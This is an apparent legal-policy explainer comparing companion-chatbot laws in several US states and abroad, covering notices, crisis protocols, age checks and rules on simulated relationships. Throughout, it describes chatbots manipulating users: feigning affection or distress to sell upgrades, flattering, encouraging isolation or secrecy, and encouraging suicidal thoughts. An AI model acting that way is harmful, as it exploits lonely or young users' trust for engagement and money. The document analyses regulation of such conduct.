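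A disclosure can also lose its effect. The FTC judges a message by its overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so an operator cannot rely on a notice that nobody sees, as JDI tried to do with its symbol. It also should not be able to rely on a clear notice that the character then contradicts, for instance by saying that the company forces it to deny its feelings. Several US states now require companion apps to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but a user can accept this and still believe that the machine cares about him. If the character keeps encouraging that belief to sell upgrades, the operator's claim that everyone understood the fiction becomes much less convincing.

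### Pressure without a lie

Some of the most troubling sales methods involve no false statement. A character might ask the user to buy an upgrade at two in the morning, just after the user has described a bereavement. US law against unfair practices could apply even if the law against deception does not. The FTC can act against a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A single $20 payment would make a weak case, though small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The FTC would have a stronger case against an operator that identified its loneliest customers and repeatedly timed its offers for moments of distress. It would need evidence that these methods work, and experiments on manipulative chatbot messages can help provide it.

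British consumer law applies more directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits aggressive selling, which includes exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits the person's ability to make an informed decision. A regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A company may well hold that kind of power over a user who confides in its companion every night, but a regulator would still have to identify the pressure, and charging for a lovable companion would not be enough.

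Judges developed an older doctrine, undue influence, for individual gifts and contracts. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it nearly all her property while under a vow of obedience to its head. Nobody had lied to her, and the head had not sought the money for herself. The English Court of Appeal nevertheless thought she could have recovered what remained of the property if she had sued sooner after leaving.

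Under the modern English rule, a court may presume undue influence if someone placed trust and confidence in the other party and then made a transaction that calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that the person decided freely, often by proving that they had independent advice. A $20 upgrade would not call for an explanation, but an isolated man spending his savings on virtual gifts for a character he talked to for hours a day would.

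A user suing to recover his money would have to persuade a court that trusting a fictional character amounts to trusting the company behind it. The company would answer that it never asked for his trust and sold him only entertainment. But it created the character and received the money, so it could hardly expect to keep the benefit of his trust while denying that he trusted it. If the court agreed with him, he could seek a refund without proving that the character had ever lied to him.

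## What did the first companion-chatbot laws require?

The law on fraud and undue influence helps users only after they have handed over money, and it does nothing about a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. New York and California were the first states to impose duties on companion AI operators that apply before anyone is hurt. New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, was passed in May 2025 as part of the state budget and took effect on 5 November. California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) took effect on 1 January 2026.

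### What counts as a companion

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, whether intimate, romantic or platonic. The law covers only systems that do all three of the following: remember earlier sessions and preferences to personalise the conversation, ask emotional questions the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

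The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead defines a companion chatbot by what it can do for its user. To qualify, a system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. It does not have to ask unprompted questions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's, and the two give different results when applied to actual kinds of product.

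A romance app with a virtual girlfriend that remembers the user's birthday, asks how he is feeling and talks with him about his divorce clearly meets both definitions. The app's maker could try to avoid New York's law by programming the chatbot never to bring up feelings first, but that change would not affect whether California's law applies.

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is harder to classify. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, so the operator would point to advertisements about coding and spreadsheets. Even if that failed, the state would have to show that the assistant asks emotional questions unprompted and that the company designed it to simulate a relationship. The law firm Manatt, in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, reads the definition broadly enough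 to include chatbots that were not designed as companions. The word "designed" makes that reading difficult, though a company that trains its assistant to ask about people's moods is partly designing a companion.

California's law more clearly covers the assistant, because a bot only has to be capable of serving as a companion. The law's exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots used solely for the listed business and technical purposes. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* named ChatGPT as an example of a product the law would cover.

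California exempts a video-game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other topics unrelated to the game. An innkeeper who only gives directions to the dragon is exempt, but a travelling companion who also talks about the player's exams loses the exemption, and the law covers him if he can meet a player's social needs. New York has no exemption for games, but its law rarely covers game characters, because most ask about the quest rather than the player's life.

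Both states define "operator" broadly. California's definition covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, wherever the company is based. New York's includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, which makes it harder for a parent company to avoid responsibility by running the service through a small subsidiary. Neither definition covers someone who runs a downloaded model at home for their own use, since nobody else is providing the service.

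### Notices, crisis referrals and reports

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For every user, at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours | For any user, if a reasonable person would take it for a human; for known minors, always |
| Break reminders | None | For known minors, at least every three hours |
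| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address what users say, with referral to a crisis service | A published protocol to stop the chatbot producing such content, with referral to a crisis service |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Reports to the state | None | Every year from 1 July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
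| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The two notices address different harms. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, explained in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that people who know they are talking to software still start to treat it as human. He thought a reminder would interrupt the process by which they become attached. On that reasoning the notice has to reach people who are not fooled, and New York's does. California's general notice only prevents deception, so an app that calls itself an "AI girlfriend" may never have to show it to an adult. (Whether reminders weaken anyone's attachment is a question for research.)

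New York's three-hour rule also has a practical weakness. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the statute does not specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes at a time, ten times a day, might see only one notice.

The self-harm duties are stricter, because an operator without a protocol may not offer the chatbot at all. Bores compared New York's rule to the laws that make some professionals report a person at risk, but Article 47 only requires the company to refer the user to help, such as the 988 suicide hotline. It does not require anyone to alert a parent or doctor. California's protocol must also cover what the chatbot itself says. This matters because a character could display the hotline number and then return to a romantic scene about dying together. Still, the duty is to maintain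 a protocol for preventing such messages, and a single failure does not prove that the operator had none.

To detect suicidal thoughts, operators have to monitor conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that they may need to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users' mental health, which could conflict with privacy law. A safety rule can therefore add to the intimate records that make companion apps risky.

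California requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Operators must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols, without identifying any user. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean better detection, more users in distress or more false positives, and operators do not have to report how many users they have or what happened after a referral.

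SB 243 protects minors from sexual content less than its summary suggests. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. This clause would not forbid a chatbot from describing a sexual scene in words to a 14-year-old, as long as it didn't tell the child to do anything. The federal law against sending obscene material to children under 16 might forbid it.

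These duties to minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. A company that never asks users' ages can argue that it did not know, although from 2027 another California law will require apps to request the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. The only duty aimed at children that applies regardless of what the operator knows is to warn all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is mainly useful to parents.

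### No ban on romance for adults

Neither law bans adults from having romantic or sexual relationships with chatbots, or companies from offering them. New York's law mentions intimate and romantic relationships in its definition but requires only a notice and a crisis protocol. Its legislators treated romance as a reason to regulate the operator, not as a wrong in itself. Both laws differ in this way from the bans on childlike dolls, which legislators defended partly on the basis of what such products express.

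The laws also don't restrict most forms of emotional manipulation. A character can declare its love and then offer a $20 upgrade without breaking either law, as long as the required notices appear. Neither law limits flattery, attempts to make users feel guilty for leaving, or claims to have feelings, unless such a claim would make a reasonable person think the chatbot was human.

Article 47 also omits harm to third parties. Its safety protocol covers only suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that encouraged a user to attack someone would not trigger it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes another New York bill, S 5668, that would have extended the protocol to physical or financial harm to others.

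### The deaths of young users and the vetoed bill

Suicide shaped these laws more than any other harm. After Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in 2024, several states began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). New York's legislators had such cases in mind when they voted, and some spoke of minors who had become emotionally dependent on a bot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, while California's legislature was still working on its bills. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, a law that covers only products designed as companions could miss cases like his.

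California legislators considered two rival bills. One of them, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, was stricter in its earlier versions. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis from July, still listed audits among the bill's requirements, and BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) summarises a version that would also have barred unpredictable rewards designed to keep people chatting. The final bill included neither provision. LAist reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, switched from opposing SB 243 to supporting it, while Common Sense Media and the campaign group Tech Oversight moved their support to the rival bill.

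That rival, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The trade association's coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, calling its definitions vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable in a letter (CCIA (2025)). Other critics, cited in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), said the bill would have required factually accurate answers and so made companies and regulators decide what is true.

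Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064 hours later. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* quotes his objection that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He promised to develop another bill the next year.

Newsom's prediction was plausible. A language model's replies vary, and a persistent user can get many models to produce something their makers tried to prevent, so few companies could confidently say that their product was not foreseeably capable of harm. But this is also the best argument for AB 1064, because one can reasonably ask why a company should offer children a product that it cannot be sure won't encourage them to self-harm. SB 243 lets the company offer it, with warnings and a protocol. Connecticut has since adopted a foreseeability test similar to the one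 Newsom rejected.

### What twelve states agree on

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found four common principles, though not every state had adopted all four.

| Rule | States | How the laws differ |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | All 12 | Some require one notice at the start, others repeat it |
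| Crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm | All 12 | Several add other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence |
| Extra protection for minors | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) | Most apply if the operator knows or has reason to know the user's age |
| No posing as a licensed professional | Several | Most concern mental health care; Colorado adds lawyers and dietitians |

New York's and California's first laws did not include a rule against chatbots posing as professionals, although the danger was already visible. According to the Illinois attorney general, some Character.AI characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. A general notice that the chatbot is not human does not correct a false claim that it is qualified.

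The laws also agree less than they appear to in the table, because they cover different products. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska include any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction, while most of the others cover only bots that sustain a relationship across sessions. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to take commercially reasonable steps to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

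Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force when Tobey and colleagues wrote. The other nine take effect in 2027, so their shared rules are untested in practice. New York will stop being an exception in its treatment of minors in January 2027, when a second law will prohibit certain chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

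### Enforcement so far

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, does not appear to have sued anyone under Article 47 by early December 2026. Only her office can enforce the statute directly, because it does not expressly let users sue, as Mitrani notes in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

James did act against Character.AI in bankruptcy court. After the company filed in October 2026, she and other attorneys general asked the court to attach child-safety and privacy protections to any sale (*New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do, but the states feared that a buyer might lift those restrictions. Article 47 would bind a buyer who served New Yorkers, but it has no special rules for minors and does not limit the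 sale of conversations.

A Californian family's lawsuit may be an early test of SB 243. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that a mother is suing over days of sexually explicit role-play between her nine-year-old daughter and a chatbot on the app PolyBuzz. Her lawyer says the girl saw an advertisement on YouTube and downloaded the app without any age check or warning. The suit alleges negligence, product liability, and a breach of California's chatbot law, presumably SB 243.

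If so, the family will immediately have to meet the knowledge requirement. An operator that never checked the girl's age can argue that it did not know she was a child, unless the chat logs show that she told the chatbot. It would be easier to prove that the suitability warning was missing, because every user should receive one, but the family must also show that she was injured as a result. A nine-year-old might well have ignored the warning, but a parent who saw it might have acted on it. The claim against Google also depends on whether an app store "makes a companion chatbot platform available" or merely distributes someone else's platform.

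Damages under SB 243 could be small or very large because the statute does not define a single violation. A court would have to decide whether a month of missing reminders counts as one violation or dozens. At $1,000 per violation, that count could affect the award more than the actual losses in a suit on behalf of many users. But each user would still need to have been injured, and someone who merely did not receive a notice may not have been.

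States have relied on older consumer-protection laws for their largest cases. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a suit alleging that Character.AI exposed minors to sexualised conversations and misled their parents. On 14 October 2026 eight other states sued OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that the company made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. Three of the eight, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have companion-chatbot laws that do not take effect until 2027. The older laws let the states challenge the design of the relationship, which New York's and California's first statutes barely address. But the states will have to prove that the design or the company's statements about it were unfair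 or deceptive.

### The California rules for minors that lasted a year

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, the successor to SB 243 that he had promised. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law replaces SB 243's whole clause on known minors with stricter duties. That clause required an automatic AI notice, a three-hour break reminder and measures against sexual content. SB 243's crisis protocol, general suitability warning and right to sue remain.

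However, the new safeguards start on 1 July 2027, while the deletion has no delayed date, and most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027. If a court reads the text literally, neither statute will require operators to keep sexual images from children or remind them to take a break during the six months between those dates.

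## Which newer laws restrict the simulated relationship itself?

From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will require operators to stop a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, courting a child or asking for money to keep the relationship going. These relationship rules go much further than the notices and filters for sexual content that the law also requires, because they govern how a chatbot relates to its user. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, describes such bills as an attempt to determine "the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship".

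### Manipulative engagement in Washington and Oregon

Washington and Oregon passed early versions of these rules in March 2026, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's legislators said they wanted more than a notice because companion chatbots, unlike social media and video games, can imitate empathy, affection or intimacy. They gave this reason in the findings of Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the text that the state House passed.

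HB 2225 requires notices that the chatbot is not human. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, they must appear at the start of an interaction, then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, so that a character doesn't persuade the user to disbelieve the notice.

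The relationship rule applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The House text gives eight examples:

- prompting the child to come back for emotional support or companionship
- praising the child excessively to build attachment or prolong use
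- imitating a romantic relationship
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

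The state Senate later amended the bill, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) describes most of the same techniques in the enacted law. The last example covers conduct that fraud law mostly misses, such as a character telling a 15-year-old that they can only stay together if she buys an upgrade. It applies even if the statement is true and she gets what she paid for.

Other examples are harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law does not define "excessive praise" or "trusted adult", and that the rule on secrets could cause problems in families with conflict or abuse. If a chatbot advises a girl not to tell her violent father that she plans to call a helpline, it is encouraging her to withhold information from a parent. The advice may be lawful or unlawful depending on whether he counts as a trusted adult.

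Oregon's SB 1546 covers fewer products, because its definition closely follows the three-part one in New York's Article 47. But Oregon's rules for minors are easier to trigger, because they apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks this standard probably requires companies to act on signals in the conversation. For example, a user who complains about her tenth-grade chemistry teacher has given such a signal, even if she never stated her age.

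For these users, an Oregon operator must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be sentient, simulating emotional dependence or engaging in romantic or sexual innuendo, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Oregon also prohibits reward systems that maximise engagement and messages that simulate distress when a user wants to stop. California's legislators had dropped a similar rule on rewards from SB 243.

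Both states let injured users sue. In Oregon they can recover $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, while Washington treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act and sets no fixed sum. A child who became attached to a chatbot may have no bills to show a court, so the fixed sum makes a suit in Oregon more worthwhile.

### What a chatbot is capable of

Connecticut prohibits operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain listed harms. This test depends on what the product could do, whereas Washington and Oregon judge operators by the precautions they took.

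Suppose an operator's filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to make a chatbot encourage self-harm. Under Washington's law, the operator could argue that its measures were reasonable. Under Connecticut's law, the one attempt that succeeds is evidence that the chatbot is capable of the harm, and an operator that has measured its own failure rate would have difficulty arguing that the failure was unforeseeable.

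The law's reach will depend largely on how strictly courts read "foreseeably". If it covers any failure that a determined teenager could provoke, the law becomes the total ban that Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064. If it covers only failures in ordinary use, the law is closer to a stricter version of Washington's rule. No court has decided this yet because the law does not take effect until 2027.

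### Adam's Law in California

Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot.

**Age assurance.** An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an app's operator can rely on the age signal that operating systems will have to supply from 2027, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The signal may be wrong if a child borrows a parent's tablet.

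When someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator may receive no age signal. It must then meet the standard of California's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement that she is an adult.

If an operator bars children, the law requires it to do little more than publish how it checks ages. The duties below apply to operators that admit children or choose to treat every user as a child.

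**Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must describe how it tested for them, cite the benchmarks it used and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice. This is sensible because a company can tune a model to do well on a public test without making long conversations safer.

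**Memory, notifications and time.** The chaptered text on GovBuddy sets four defaults for children:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change them, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account keeps the two-hour limit until she turns 18. The memory rule is slightly looser from age 16, and the operator can store old conversations for the teenager to resume as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile.

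These defaults can also affect adults. If an operator chooses to treat all users as children, it cannot relax the defaults for anyone until it actually knows that the person is an adult. A 50-year-old who refuses an age check could be limited to two hours a day with a chatbot that has limited memory.

The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards a child. Some concern dangerous content, such as encouragement to self-harm or take drugs. About half concern the relationship: claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion; expressing or simulating romantic interest; claiming to understand the child because of a special bond; encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support; giving praise that is out of proportion to the context; discouraging breaks; and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. The law expressly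 allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so a chatbot could still give this information to a child with a violent father.

Operators may not sell what a child tells the chatbot or use personal details from the chat to target advertisements. They may still show clearly labelled advertisements based on an interest in goods or services that the child expressed in the same session. For example, an operator could show shoe advertisements to a child who says he needs new running shoes, but should not use a child's remark that she hates her body to advertise diet pills to her.

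An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the first release if that is later, and then every two years. The lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. The public sees a shorter summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This probably exempts most companies that sell only companions, so for the first three years the audits will mainly affect the makers of general assistants.

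Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but only for breaches of certain duties, including the crisis protocol, the defaults and the barred behaviours. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law does not guarantee a minimum award.

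Summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts of the bill allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. The final law contains neither. Fraser and colleagues had argued for something like that general duty, because lists of specific harms do not address the power a company gains by controlling an intimate relationship. If an operator avoided all 14 behaviours but found another way to make children dependent, the risk assessment should catch it, and a prosecutor could act if the operator did nothing. But a harmed child could not sue over a poor risk assessment, because the assessment isn't among the duties that the child can enforce.

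### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, adds Article 48 to the General Business Law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously in June.

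Article 48 covers far more products than Article 47. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A homework tutor qualifies even if nobody would call it a companion. The exemptions for customer service and for research or technical assistance apply only if the system cannot respond on other topics, so they do not cover ChatGPT.

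The law treats a design feature as unsafe if it leads the chatbot, at any point in an interaction, to do one of the following:

1. suggest that it is a human or living individual or character, or that it feels human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. present its replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them
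4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically
5. ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, beyond directly answering a prompt
6. use health information or personal matters that the user revealed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
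9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

Hochul wanted to keep minors away from chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The list prevents that, but it also restricts much other behavior. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson suggests that it is a human character. A 16-year-old who asks which of two poems is better invites a personal opinion, although the chatbot could probably give the same judgement without saying "I think". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in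 Levy's report that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Washington, California and New York word their rules on flattery differently. If a chatbot calls a boy's mediocre essay the best it has ever read, the Washington House text covers that praise only if it was designed to foster attachment or prolong use, which is hard to prove without internal documents. California's test is only whether the praise is disproportionate, which a court can judge from the essay. New York bans flattery whatever its degree or purpose. Honest praise for a good essay should be safe in all three states, since it isn't flattery.

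New York's memory rule has a more serious drawback. A 14-year-old might describe cutting herself on Monday and sound only tired on Wednesday. A friend would connect the two, but the chatbot may not, because the rule covers mental health information and has no safety exception. California excludes information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of conversational memory, and New York could have done the same. The rule does protect children from a company that keeps a record of their weak points, but limiting how companies may use that information would have achieved much of this protection.

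The attorney general enforces Article 48 and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Users cannot sue under it. An earlier draft would have let them sue and seek punitive damages, but the Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* to the unpredictable cost of litigation. The council also wanted the state to wait and see how Article 47 worked. That was a reasonable request on timing, but Article 47 has no rules on flattery or claimed feelings that could have been tested.

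Unlike in California, an operator cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. It could argue that one stray sentence from a language model is an accident and not a "design feature", but the phrase "at any point" makes that argument harder.

### Why New York's rules reach adults

The title of Article 48 mentions only minors, but its restrictions also apply to adults who haven't gone through an age check. The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. An operator may provide an unsafe feature only if the user is not a covered minor *and* the operator has used an approved method to determine this, so it can't avoid the restrictions by never asking users their age. For example, if a 45-year-old has never gone through an age check, the chatbot may not tell him that it missed him.

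The drafting is slightly circular, because a covered minor is defined as a user the operator knows is a minor. An operator could argue that it only has to check what it already knows. A court is unlikely to accept this, because another section requires operators to use a reasonable method to establish whether a user is a minor.

Until the attorney general's regulations are in effect, that section sets the standard. An operator can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but cannot rely on their word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

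In New York, operators of romance apps will therefore have to check every user's age, because they have almost nothing to sell without feigned emotion, memory or a personal relationship. A maker of a general assistant could instead remove those features for everyone except adults who prove their age.

### One message under five laws

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a companion app on Monday that she is sad about an exam. She doesn't use the app on Tuesday. When she opens it on Wednesday, the character writes, "I missed you yesterday, are you still sad about your exam?" Here the character claims to have a feeling, asks an unprompted question about the girl's feelings, and draws on an earlier session. The table assumes that all five laws are fully in force and that the operator knows her age.

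| Law | A 15-year-old | An adult |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | Probably a manipulative technique | Allowed |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | "I missed you" is a problem; the question probably isn't | Allowed |
| Connecticut | No ban on the message itself | Allowed |
| California, Adam's Law | "I missed you" is a problem; remembering the exam requires a parent to turn on memory | Allowed once the operator has determined the user's age |
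| New York, Article 48 | Every part is a problem | Allowed once the operator has checked the user's age |

The Washington result is uncertain. None of the eight examples in the House text fits exactly, because the girl has already come back and is not trying to leave. But the examples only illustrate the general phrase, and a message like this plausibly prolongs an emotional relationship. If the app had sent it as a notification on Tuesday, it would clearly have been a prompt to return for companionship, and Adam's Law would have blocked it by default.

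In Oregon and California, a chatbot's claim to have missed a user would matter because it implies that the software has emotions. One such message would not prove a violation, since operators in both states only have to take reasonable measures. In Connecticut, the message would matter mainly as evidence of what else the chatbot might be able to do.

The message would violate New York's rules on several grounds, because it claims emotion, implies a personal relationship, asks about her feelings unprompted, and uses a personal matter from an earlier session. Her parents cannot consent on her behalf. In California, they could turn on memory, and the character could then ask how she felt about the exam, as long as it did not encourage her to rely on it for support.

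The five laws place almost no restrictions on simulated relationships with adults. Once an operator has established that a user is over 18, none of the laws prevents a character from claiming to have missed him, even if he is lonely, though the ordinary notice requirements still apply. If the operator never checks his age, Washington and Oregon still allow the message, New York forbids it, and California requires the operator to treat him as a child.

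### China, Australia and the European Union

China's rules extend to adults. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. A final version followed in April 2026 and appears to have taken effect on 15 July. The draft banned providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It required them to watch for signs of dependence and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user mentioned suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

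The draft also required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and it banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. No US statute discussed here specifically protects elderly people. The Chinese approach gives more weight to adult vulnerability than the American one, but it requires providers to assess every user's emotional state, in a country where companies can do little to keep such records from the government.

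Australia mainly regulates the content companions produce. Since March 2026, a code under its Online Safety Act has required companion services that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages and keep that material from children. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Fraser and colleagues consider the code's access controls and accountability requirements strong, but say it needs more rules on harmful relationships. The exam message illustrates their point, because it contains nothing sexual or dangerous and so falls largely outside the code.

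The European Union has no law specifically on companion AI. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Like SB 243's general notice, this requirement adds little for users who already know.

Companion chatbots have also been subject to Article 5 of the same act since February 2025, although Fraser and colleagues say that only these transparency duties have applied to them. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans protect adults. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

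But Article 5 is hard to use. Under its ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, led to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that said "I missed you yesterday" would fall far short of that test. A system that identified isolated users and feigned despair to keep them from leaving might meet it, if the regulator could prove the harm.

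### Federal bills and pre-emption

Companies in the United States face a growing number of overlapping state rules, and they can often comply with several laws by following the strictest. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, suggests that Adam's Law could set a national standard. But New York has stricter rules on how chatbots talk to minors, so a national product would more likely combine New York's limits on conversation with California's time limits and audits.

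Congress could replace this patchwork. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot operators to verify every user's age. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would instead require a parent's consent. The SAFE Bots Act, part of a House package called the KIDS Act, relies mainly on notices and break reminders, much as SB 243 did. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

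Some federal politicians want to block state AI laws through pre-emption, in which a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported.

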